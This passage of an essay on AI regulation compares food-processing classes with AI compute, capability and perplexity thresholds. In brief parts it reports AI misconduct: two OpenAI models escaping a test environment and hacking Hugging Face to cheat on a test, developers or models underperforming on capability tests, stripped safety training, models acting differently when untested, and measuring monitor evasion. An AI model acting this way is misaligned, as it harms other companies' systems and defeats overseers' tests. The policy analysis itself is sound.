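The journal published the work of Braesco and colleagues under the label "Industry Research". A fund partly sponsored by food companies paid for the survey tool and the statistics, which came to less than 5% of the total cost, and some of the researchers had separate grants from food companies. The researchers state that the funders had no part in the design or analysis. Companies that sell ultra-processed food benefit when NOVA looks unworkable, so the label is a good reason to check the method. Specialists from industry agreed with one another about as much as nutrition researchers did (0.35 against 0.32), so they don't seem to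 have lowered the overall agreement. The choice of foods is a bigger concern, because a different selection might have produced more agreement. All the packaged products were dairy foods, breads or mixed dishes, which the team picked partly because their recipes vary. Participants also couldn't discuss hard cases or correct earlier answers, as a research team normally could.

Another way to get agreement is to replace judgement with rules based on a product's ingredients. In 2025 researchers tried five such rules on 9,860 packaged products sold in Brazil and compared the results with the usual method, which goes by a product's name and category. The usual method classed 70% of the products as ultra-processed. The narrowest rule, which counted only substances rarely used in home cooking, gave 47%. The broadest gave 72% because it also counted every additive that can have a cosmetic use, even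 if it has other uses. The rule that best matched the usual method overall counted those rarely used substances and additives whose only function is cosmetic. It included 83% of the products that the usual method classed as ultra-processed and left out 77% of the others.

People who apply the same rule to the same label should agree, but they then disagree about which rule to use. The usual method classes 21% of cheeses as ultra-processed, the best-matching rule 40%, and the broadest rule 84%. These percentages don't show which cheeses are bad for people, because the researchers checked their rules against another way of sorting, not against people's health.

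### Does processing predict harm?

Researchers can use cohort studies or feeding trials to test whether the way foods are made predicts people's health. Feeding trials control what people eat but usually last only weeks. Monteiro and colleagues reviewed 104 cohort studies of adults, 92 of which linked ultra-processed diets to a higher risk of death or at least one chronic disease. Across 20 studies, people who ate the most ultra-processed food had an 18% higher risk of dying from any cause than people who ate the least. If 100 in every 1,000 people who ate the least died during a study, about 118 in every 1,000 who ate the most would die. They found no association with colorectal cancer or with deaths from cancer overall.

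Ultra-processed diets also tend to contain more sugar and saturated fat and less fibre, so ordinary nutrients might explain the whole pattern. But Monteiro and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 64 of 66 associations with disease remained statistically significant after researchers adjusted for factors like salt, sugar, fat or overall diet quality. This is fairly good evidence that nutrients aren't the full explanation. However, the count doesn't show how much each association shrank, and a weak association can stay significant in a very large study.

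Researchers can also adjust only for what they have measured. *Ultra-Processed Foods Controversy*, a 2026 review, points out that people who eat a lot of ultra-processed food may also smoke more, exercise less, earn less and have poorer access to healthcare. Most of the 104 studies adjusted for smoking and exercise, but no adjustment is perfect. Diet measurements are also rough. Louie notes that a standard questionnaire might record how often someone eats white bread but not whether it came from a factory or a bakery, which is the distinction NOVA depends on.

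Feeding trials avoid much of this, because the same people eat both diets. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, kept 20 adults in a research unit at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers designed the two diets' meals to match in calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and told people to eat as much as they liked. Participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while they lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet.

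The diets still differed in ways that might explain the result. The researchers matched the fibre by dissolving supplements in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals, and the weight of those drinks made the two diets look equal in calories per gram. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals had about 85% more calories per gram. People also ate these meals faster. The ultra-processed diet contained slightly less protein, but Hall and colleagues calculated that eating extra to make up for it could explain at most about half of the difference in calories eaten. Louie objects that six of the seven unprocessed dinners were salads, which may have been less appealing. But the participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, which weakens that objection.

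*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial called UPDATE. Its 55 participants were staff of a London hospital who were overweight or obese and got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. They lived at home and received all their food for eight weeks on each diet, with a four-week break between. Unlike the diets in Hall's trial, both followed the British government's advice on healthy eating, so the ultra-processed one included products such as breakfast cereals, ready meals and plant-based alternatives with improved nutrients.

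People lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. The results for heart health were mixed. Triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, fell more on the minimally processed diet, but LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, fell more on the ultra-processed one. Changes in blood pressure and blood sugar did not differ significantly between the diets. The ultra-processed food again had more calories per gram. Of the 55 participants, 50 were women, so the results may not apply to everyone.

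An ultra-processed diet led to weight gain in one trial and weight loss in the other. The participants and their usual diets differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but being ultra-processed clearly didn't determine whether people gained or lost. In both trials, the less processed diet did better on weight. Processing therefore seems to predict something about weight over a few weeks that the usual nutrient figures miss. The evidence on disease over many years comes from cohort studies and is less secure.

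It is also unclear which part of processing causes the harm. If the main causes are calories per gram and the speed at which people eat, a regulator could measure both in the finished food and ignore the ingredient list. Khandpur replies, correctly, that a class can be useful for prediction before anyone understands the mechanism. But without knowing the mechanism, it's hard to tell which foods to exempt or what a manufacturer should change to make a product safer.

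Official bodies have judged this evidence differently. Dicken and colleagues note that the World Health Organization recommends eating less ultra-processed food, while expert committees in Britain and the United States found too little evidence to include that advice in their dietary guidelines.

### Why a research category can make a poor law

Researchers use NOVA mostly to estimate what share of someone's diet is ultra-processed. Misclassifying one yogurt barely changes that share and harms no one. Researchers can also avoid foods that are hard to classify. For the minimally processed diet in UPDATE, the team had meals cooked from individual ingredients to avoid classifying shop-bought mixed dishes. A regulator has to classify everything on sale, and a wrong decision could exclude a product from school canteens. Companies then have a reason to change the product until it gets the classification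 they want.

Some of NOVA's supporters make the same point. *Identifying ultra-processed foods for policy*, a comment in *Nature Medicine* by Moran, Khandpur and Roberto, calls marker additives a reliable way to identify ultra-processed food for research but argues against writing them into law. Khandpur also co-wrote the *Lancet* paper and led the *Nature Food* defence.

They object that the world's food supply contains thousands of cosmetic additives and that no regulator keeps a complete list. They also object that the same additive can be a marker of ultra-processing in one product and not in another. Xanthan gum counts when it thickens a product but not when it preserves it, and manufacturers don't have to disclose why they used it. Their main worry is that companies will replace a banned additive with a similar one. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned the colouring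 Red Dye No. 2 over cancer concerns in 1976, food companies turned to Red Dye No. 3, and nearly fifty years passed before that was banned over the same concerns. After several countries banned the chemical bisphenol A from baby bottles, companies switched to close relatives with similar effects on hormones.

Sorting foods by their nutrients instead of by how they were made doesn't stop companies from designing products around the rule either. Moran and colleagues describe American school meals that meet official limits on salt and fat with reduced-sodium pepperoni pizza and macaroni cheese boiled in a bag. These meals are still the kind of food that supporters of the limits had hoped to replace.

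One proposal is to define the foods that are *not* ultra-processed, one category at a time, and treat everything else as ultra-processed. A yogurt would qualify if it contained only milk, live cultures and permitted additions such as fruit, honey or sugar. Any other ingredient, including a newly invented one, would make it ultra-processed. Manufacturers would have to prove that a new preservative was needed for safety, whereas under a list of banned markers the regulator has to find and list each new additive.

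This closes the loophole, but it would put a harmless new ingredient in the strict class until someone approved it, and experts would have to write and maintain a separate definition for every kind of food. A very sugary yogurt could also pass. Moran and colleagues answer that governments can still limit sugar through other rules, which amounts to admitting that a production criterion isn't enough on its own.

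American lawmakers and agencies are now trying to define ultra-processed food. In July 2025 the FDA and the US Department of Agriculture formally asked for information to help them develop a federal definition. California put its own definition into a school-meals law in October 2025. Under that law, a product is generally ultra-processed if it contains an additive of one of the listed kinds and either is high in saturated fat, salt or added sugar or contains a non-sugar sweetener. State health officials must then identify the ultra-processed foods "of concern", which schools must start phasing out by July 2029.

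The California definition considers both how a food was made and what it contains, so it can exclude a wholesome loaf made with an emulsifier. This partly answers the objection about mixed classes. It does less to answer the objection about substitution, because a manufacturer can still reduce the salt to just under the limit.

### Modified crops: the technique or the trait

Governments have faced a similar choice over genetically modified crops. The European Union regulates mainly by technique. If a developer makes oilseed rape tolerate a weedkiller by inserting a gene from another species, the plant needs approval as a genetically modified organism. If the developer gets the same tolerance by the older method of exposing cells to chemicals that cause random mutations, EU law exempts the plant from those rules. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the exemption does not cover plants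 produced by newer methods of inducing mutations, including gene editing. In 2023 the European Commission proposed looser rules for many of these plants. Canada regulates "plants with novel traits" and requires an assessment of both kinds of weedkiller-tolerant oilseed rape, because the trait could affect weeds and neighbouring fields however the developer produced it. The Canadian rule follows the likely source of harm more closely, but someone has to decide what counts as novel, which is harder than checking which technique a laboratory used.

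### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The three criticisms of NOVA also apply to classes of AI, but much of the evidence that researchers used to test those criticisms has no equivalent for AI. Despite changes in recipes, cola and sausages have remained similar enough for researchers to follow the same people for nearly three decades and treat what they ate as the same sort of food throughout. Most of the cohort studies in the *Lancet* review lasted between five and fourteen years. A leading AI model may have a successor within months, so most of its users would have moved to other models long before a five-year study of the people it affected ended, even if the study began on the day of the model's release.

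Food researchers can also use records kept for other reasons, since doctors diagnose diabetes and officials register deaths whether or not anyone suspects that food played a part. Nobody keeps a comparable register of qualified people whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected, and the applicants may not know that software was involved. In the EU, the duty to monitor listed high-risk systems after sale doesn't begin until December 2027. For now, regulators have very few recorded outcomes they could use to check whether AI systems above some threshold cause more harm than those below it.

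The right comparison is also less obvious for AI than for food. The best defence of NOVA rests on comparing an ultra-processed food with a less processed version of the same food, such as packaged bread with bread made from a simple recipe. A hiring tool built on a large model could be compared with one built on a small model, with older software that counts keywords, or with a human recruiter, and whether it looks dangerous or fair might depend on which is chosen.

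AI is easier to study than diet in one respect. Nutrition researchers rely on proxies partly because the harm takes so long to appear, whereas a tester can show a hiring model thousands of pairs of matched applicants before anyone uses it. An AI regulator therefore has less need of a proxy for harms that show up in a short test, such as different treatment of applicants with different names. But for harms that depend on years of use, or on how millions of people respond to a system, the regulator is in a worse position than nutrition researchers were in 2009.

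## Why sort models by training compute?

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for sorting models by training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but consider it the best available way to pick out general-purpose models that might cause large-scale harm. Developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, and they can't reduce it without making the model worse. Outsiders can check the figure. And because compute is expensive, a threshold doesn't affect most small developers. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues make much the same case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, as do Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. Lennart Heim co-wrote all three, so their agreement isn't independent support.

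### Counting the operations

For a language model, the usual estimate needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Training takes about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

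Meta, the owner of Facebook, gives both numbers for its largest Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold, but well under half of the 10^26 in the American state laws. A small model can stay below both thresholds even when trained on more text. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which *UberWeb* (2026) calculates as 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the EU figure. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

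A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, each performing about 400 trillion operations a second in one reported set-up. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take about 67 days. An inspector who knew how many chips Meta used and for how long could therefore check the figure without seeing the training data or the code. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report the results of both methods. These differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds.

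### Why more compute should bring more capability

Sorting models by training compute is useful only if compute tracks what models can do. Supporters rely on scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As training compute rises, models get steadily better at predicting the next token in text they have not seen. More compute makes it possible to train a larger model, which can store more patterns, on more text, which contains more patterns to learn. Predicting text well can also require skills beyond grammar. For example, being able to do arithmetic helps a model predict the last line of a worked sum.

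A model's size and its training data have to grow together to use compute efficiently. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates the best way to divide a given amount of compute between them. By one of its methods, a model with 10 billion parameters should train on about 220 billion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters on about 26.5 trillion. The larger model has 100 times the parameters and about 120 times the text, so it takes about 12,000 times the compute. If developers divide their compute sensibly, the total reflects both size and data.

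Meta relied on these regularities to plan its largest Llama 3 model. It trained smaller models, using at most 10^22 FLOP each, and used the results to choose the size of the largest one, which would take 3,800 times as much compute. It also forecast that model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. To make it, Meta first related compute to the probability that the small models gave to the correct answers. Then, using some older and larger models as well, it related that probability to the share of questions answered correctly.

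That result comes from one test of models that one company trained in much the same way. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimate that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but for only about a third of the differences among all 809 models. It is therefore a better guide among the most advanced models, where its supporters want to use it. However, Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and performance has weakened as developers have found other ways to improve their models.

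A more capable model isn't necessarily more dangerous. Heim and Koessler argue that people can misuse such a model for worse purposes and will rely on it more, so its failures matter more. But it may fail less often, and they concede that no data shows which effect is larger.

### What compute offers that other measures don't

Heim and Koessler rated compute and ten other metrics on several features. The ratings are their own first-pass judgements, not measurements. These are five of the eleven:

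| Metric | Link to risk | Ease of measuring | Difficulty of evading | Available before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Applications | High for some risks, low for others | Medium | Medium | Sometimes |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
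| Actual harm | High | Low | Medium | No |

Training compute is the only one of the eleven metrics that is easy to measure, hard to evade and available before training, although it isn't the metric most closely linked to risk. Capability tests get a low rating for resistance to evasion because a developer could make a model do badly on a test while keeping the ability the test is meant to detect. Cutting compute usually makes the model itself worse, although better methods, including distillation, can offset some of the loss.

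Knowing a model's training compute early lets its developer protect it against theft during training. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers can be reasonably sure that a model will cross a compute threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. A regulator notified then would learn that a large model was coming, but very little about what it would be able to do.

Outsiders can check training compute more in principle than in practice. Companies that rent out chips can see how much their customers use, and a regulator could require them to identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to confirm them or to detect an undisclosed training run. Erben and colleagues add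 that it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand records from cloud companies.

A compute threshold spares small developers because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million and the compute for a 10^26 run about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. But the compute a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold will cover more small developers over time unless regulators raise it.

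Sparing small developers became a central argument in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and compute or on its actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that someone still has to decide which models to examine for those risks. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would require thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of models that predictably have none, and only the largest companies could afford them. This is a good argument for having some threshold, but a revenue threshold would also spare start-ups, so the case for using compute in particular depends on its link to capability.

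### Why a filter can tolerate false alarms

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and five of them are dangerous. Twenty models exceed a compute threshold, including four of the dangerous ones. A law that banned every model above the threshold would ban 16 harmless ones. If the law required tests instead, those 16 models would be tested unnecessarily but could then go on sale. Testing all 1,000 models would mean 995 unnecessary tests.

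The fifth dangerous model falls below the threshold, so nobody tests it. Good tests can correct a filter's false alarms, but they can't catch a model the filter misses. This is a reason to set the threshold low, though a low threshold can overwhelm the testers. Erben and colleagues want the EU to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising its threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Llama 3's largest model, from July 2024, would then fall below the threshold. They are less worried about misses because the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold.

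Heim and Koessler conclude from this that, in general, cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. A compute threshold is therefore suitable for deciding when developers must notify a regulator, test a model and assess its risks. It can also trigger some precautions, such as protecting the model against theft, provided the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Regulators in other fields already use similar filters. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller assessment of the ecological risk only if it does.

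Some proposals would use compute alone to decide whether a model may be trained. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "pause button" that would stop training runs above a compute ceiling, partly through limits built into the chips. They argue that capability tests can't detect kinds of failure nobody has thought of, so a model that passes might still be dangerous. This is a weakness in any plan that leaves the final decision to tests.

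But false alarms do far more harm under a ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the ceiling in this proposal as 10^25 FLOP, which would have prohibited Meta from training its largest Llama 3 model. Three other proposals on the same list require licensing or monitoring above a lower threshold and ban training only at 100 times as much compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also use broad capability tests to adjust their ceiling as training methods improve, so their proposal still depends partly on tests.

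### Regulating what goes into AI

Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* makes a broader argument for aiming policy at inputs. Product regulation works well when a product has a settled purpose and a regulator can compare its harms with those of an older product. Advanced AI has no settled purpose. The knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor could also help a criminal, and a developer can't easily remove one use without damaging the other. Leicht thinks product rules offer no way to weigh the good uses against the bad, because a company liable for an injury gets no credit for the people its system has helped.

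Leicht also argues that responsibility becomes harder to assign as AI agents act more independently, because an agent may do things that neither its developer nor its user could have predicted. Other harms build up across many products. If smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health, no review of the first iPhone would have revealed it. Product rules also tend not to cover models that a company uses only internally.

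Leicht uses "inputs" to mean the companies that build AI as well as data, compute and who controls them. Transparency rules for developers therefore count as input-based rules, so this isn't specifically a defence of FLOP thresholds. A compute threshold helps with internal use because it can cover a model that is never sold. But it does little about harms that build up across products, because it applies to each model separately, and a thousand companion chatbots could all run on models below the threshold.

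Leicht accepts that looser control of outputs would allow some preventable harms in the near future. Allowing a harm is easier to accept when nobody can specify it in advance than when a short test can reveal it, as with bias in a hiring tool.

### Doesn't it matter how people use the model?

A compute threshold treats a model the same way whether it ranks job applicants or suggests recipes. Heim and Koessler agree and say most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute. They want rules on discrimination in hiring to depend on the application, and rules on copyright and privacy to cover every general-purpose model. They would use compute only to select models for a closer look at large-scale risks. The AI Act roughly follows this division. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, noted in 2025 that lawmakers first built the Act around systems in particular contexts, and added separate rules based on compute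 after models like those behind ChatGPT appeared.

This reply is less convincing against another version of the objection, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker raised in 2024. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her argument that a model's capability depends partly on how people use it. For example, a user can have a model attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. The training total leaves out this extra inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. If a smaller model becomes dangerous only with that extra compute, the filter never selects it for the closer look.

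Ansari would keep training thresholds as a "useful pre-screen" and add rules for models in use. Transformer suggests that regulators could count inference compute as well, but nobody can know that total before people start using the model, so regulators would lose one of the main advantages of compute. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a three-way split among researchers between those who favour well-designed compute thresholds, those who would avoid them, and those who would use them only alongside measures closer to risk.

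### Do the laws use compute as a filter?

If compute is only a filter, crossing the threshold should lead to an examination, and what the developer has to do next should depend on the results. President Biden's executive order came close to this. Developers of models above the threshold had to notify the government, describe how they protected the models and share the results of their safety tests. The order pressured them to run tests and improve security but did not directly require either.

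The AI Act also requires developers of models above the threshold to reduce risks and protect those models against theft. Heim and Koessler still consider this mostly compatible with using the threshold as a filter, because codes of practice can make the required safeguards depend on test results and the developer can contest the classification. That seems right for the duty to reduce risks, since a model with few risks needs few safeguards. The security duty looks more like a precaution, because the developer of a wrongly flagged model must still secure it until the classification is overturned.

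The American state laws attach duties directly to training compute, and a good test result doesn't release a developer from them. Under Heim and Koessler's rule, the release and incident reports are light enough to be triggered by such a crude measure, but the large developers' safety frameworks and Illinois's yearly audit are harder to justify. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts might also treat heavy use of compute as a sign that a developer should have foreseen the harm its model caused.

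Even in these states, the safeguards a model needs do not depend on its training compute. This resembles the two stages that Transformer recommends, except that each large developer defines in its own framework what counts as failing the tests.

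## Why sort models by measured capabilities or effects?

Even the defenders of compute thresholds want the final classification to depend on tests, which is an argument for sorting models by test results from the start. A disclosure from Anthropic on 4 December 2026 strengthens that argument. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. If Anthropic's totals include everything that the American state laws count, these models are not frontier models under any of those laws. A rule based on test results could cover them however efficiently Anthropic had trained them.

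### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues compare four kinds of threshold and give a precedent for each from outside AI.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US businesses with at most 10 employees need not keep some records of work injuries |
| The cost of development | Training compute | US facilities that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of facility, need a permit |
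| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra scrutiny |

The second precedent is only loosely comparable, because a factory's emissions cause harm directly and the computation in a training run does not.

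Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring, by default, whatever the law is about. Lawmakers who want to spare start-ups can count employees or revenue, and those worried about misuse can test models for abilities that criminals would want. If the concern is large-scale disruption, they can look at how widely people use a model. Practical concerns may then change the choice, such as how hard the quantity is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Anyone with access to a model can rerun tests of its abilities, whereas checking a compute figure means monitoring the developer's chips. As a warning, Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York. Companies decided for themselves whether it applied to them, and few showed any sign of complying.

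They advise against thresholds based on ordinary measures of company size. Such a threshold could miss a developer like DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built hugely influential models, while covering a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. California's law, signed three months after their report, still uses revenue to define its upper tier, but only among developers that have already crossed the compute threshold.

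Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds based on test results or impact promising, but see practical problems with both. There is no agreement on which tests to trust, and the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may not know how many people use it.

### From a danger to a safeguard

A capability threshold links a danger to a test, a score on that test, and a safeguard that the developer must have in place at that score. In the hiring example, the danger is that a tool treats equally qualified applicants differently because of their names, and the paired profiles Gao and colleagues used could serve as the test. A regulator might set the limit at a gap of one percentage point and require the provider of any tool above it to fix the problem before selling it. Llama-3.1-8B, with a gap of 3.01 points, would fail, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, with a gap of 0.16,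 would pass. A compute threshold that separated these two models would put the larger one in the stricter class, even though its gap is smaller.

Whether a model can help someone make weapons is harder to test, because nobody can run the real experiment. Testers have to use a substitute, such as checking whether people with basic scientific training plan a harmless laboratory procedure better with the model than with a search engine. Someone then has to decide how much improvement counts as significant help and how closely the harmless procedure resembles a dangerous one. The score is still a proxy, though a closer one than compute. The results may also be inconclusive, as they were in Anthropic's weapons tests of Claude Opus 4.

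OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes industry-wide thresholds to guard against AI so capable that people lose control of it. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Without a number for that limit, nobody can yet say which models it would stop.

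### What testing demands

A developer can calculate compute in advance, but a capability test needs a model that is at least partly trained. By then, thieves could steal the model and the developer's own staff could use it. Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls this the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems. Safeguards required only after the test results came in would have applied too late.

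Testing also takes skilled people. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) ranks three ways of estimating capability by accuracy and cost. Training compute is the cheapest and least accurate, general benchmarks come next, and tests for specific dangerous abilities are the most accurate and most expensive.

On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained powers to demand documents from the developers of advanced models, evaluate the models and request access to them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Stan reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in July. If the unit focused on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues recommend for the EU's rules, it would have roughly two to four people per model, including managers. Developers must test these models themselves, so the unit will probably spend much of its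 time checking tests done by others.

Even a well-staffed testing unit can miss abilities. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers chose a poor set-up or allowed too few attempts. Test results also provide little evidence about an ability that nobody thought to test for.

Other people can change an open model after it has been tested. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. So a model that refused dangerous requests during testing could have modified copies that comply with them. For open models, Toh and Jain want testers to check whether the safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Tests may also fail to show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

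### Perplexity as a single measure of capability

A general score would avoid the need to name every danger first. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants AI companies to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's tools for monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

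To calculate perplexity, a tester shows a model text that it did not see in training. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability, p, that it gave to the token that actually came next. For n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its perplexity is about 2.83. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, the same as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

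Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or loss. OpenAI measures it on its internal code, which it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The GPT-4 figure below comes from Faisal's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (2026). The last two columns convert the published figures.

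| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Models begin solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 2 | About 50% |

The models' abilities changed enormously over these seemingly small steps. Pachocki admits not knowing which abilities will appear in the last range, and says developers may not be testing for them today. This uncertainty is a good reason to watch a general measure, but it also makes a limit hard to set, because nobody can say what a model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 will be able to do that a model at 0.72 cannot.

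Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The commenter considers perplexity a better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A better training method can lower perplexity while total compute stays the same.

### Anthropic's reply

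Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

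Faisal gives the figures behind this objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

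Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes from Anthropic's reply that companies could also spend the pause finding better ways to train. The limit might then speed up one kind of progress while delaying another.

Companies can't yet compare their scores, because each tests on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token with probability 1/4, while another splits it into two tokens with probability 1/2 each. Both give the word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would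 make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are. Measuring loss per character on the same text would fix both problems. The text would have to stay secret, though, or developers could train on it, so an outside body would probably have to run the test.

Perplexity can also mislead when models are compared on the same text and tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. A model that gives each of four correct tokens a probability of 51% would pick the right token every time and have a perplexity of 1.96. Another model might give three of them 95% and the fourth 30%, ranking a wrong token above it. That model would get one token in four wrong but have a lower perplexity of 1.40.

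A perplexity limit therefore has the same main weakness as a compute limit, because it uses a measure of pretraining to estimate what the finished model can do. It accounts for reinforcement learning less well than the American compute thresholds, which at least count the operations used in that stage. Neither measure includes the compute used when people run the model. Perplexity is also harder for outsiders to check than compute, because they need access to the model.

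The capability index avoids the problem with reinforcement learning because testers apply it to the finished model. But the index is still a kind of average, so two models could both score 140 when only one of them was good at finding software flaws, and a law against cyberattacks should treat them differently. Kaplan would therefore also measure how well models can get past the systems that monitor them and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. Pachocki also mentioned "other measurements", so the two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. A single capability number seems suitable for choosing which models need specific tests, much as Heim and Koessler would use compute. But the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is a strong reason not to use loss alone as a ceiling.

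### Does context matter more than the model?

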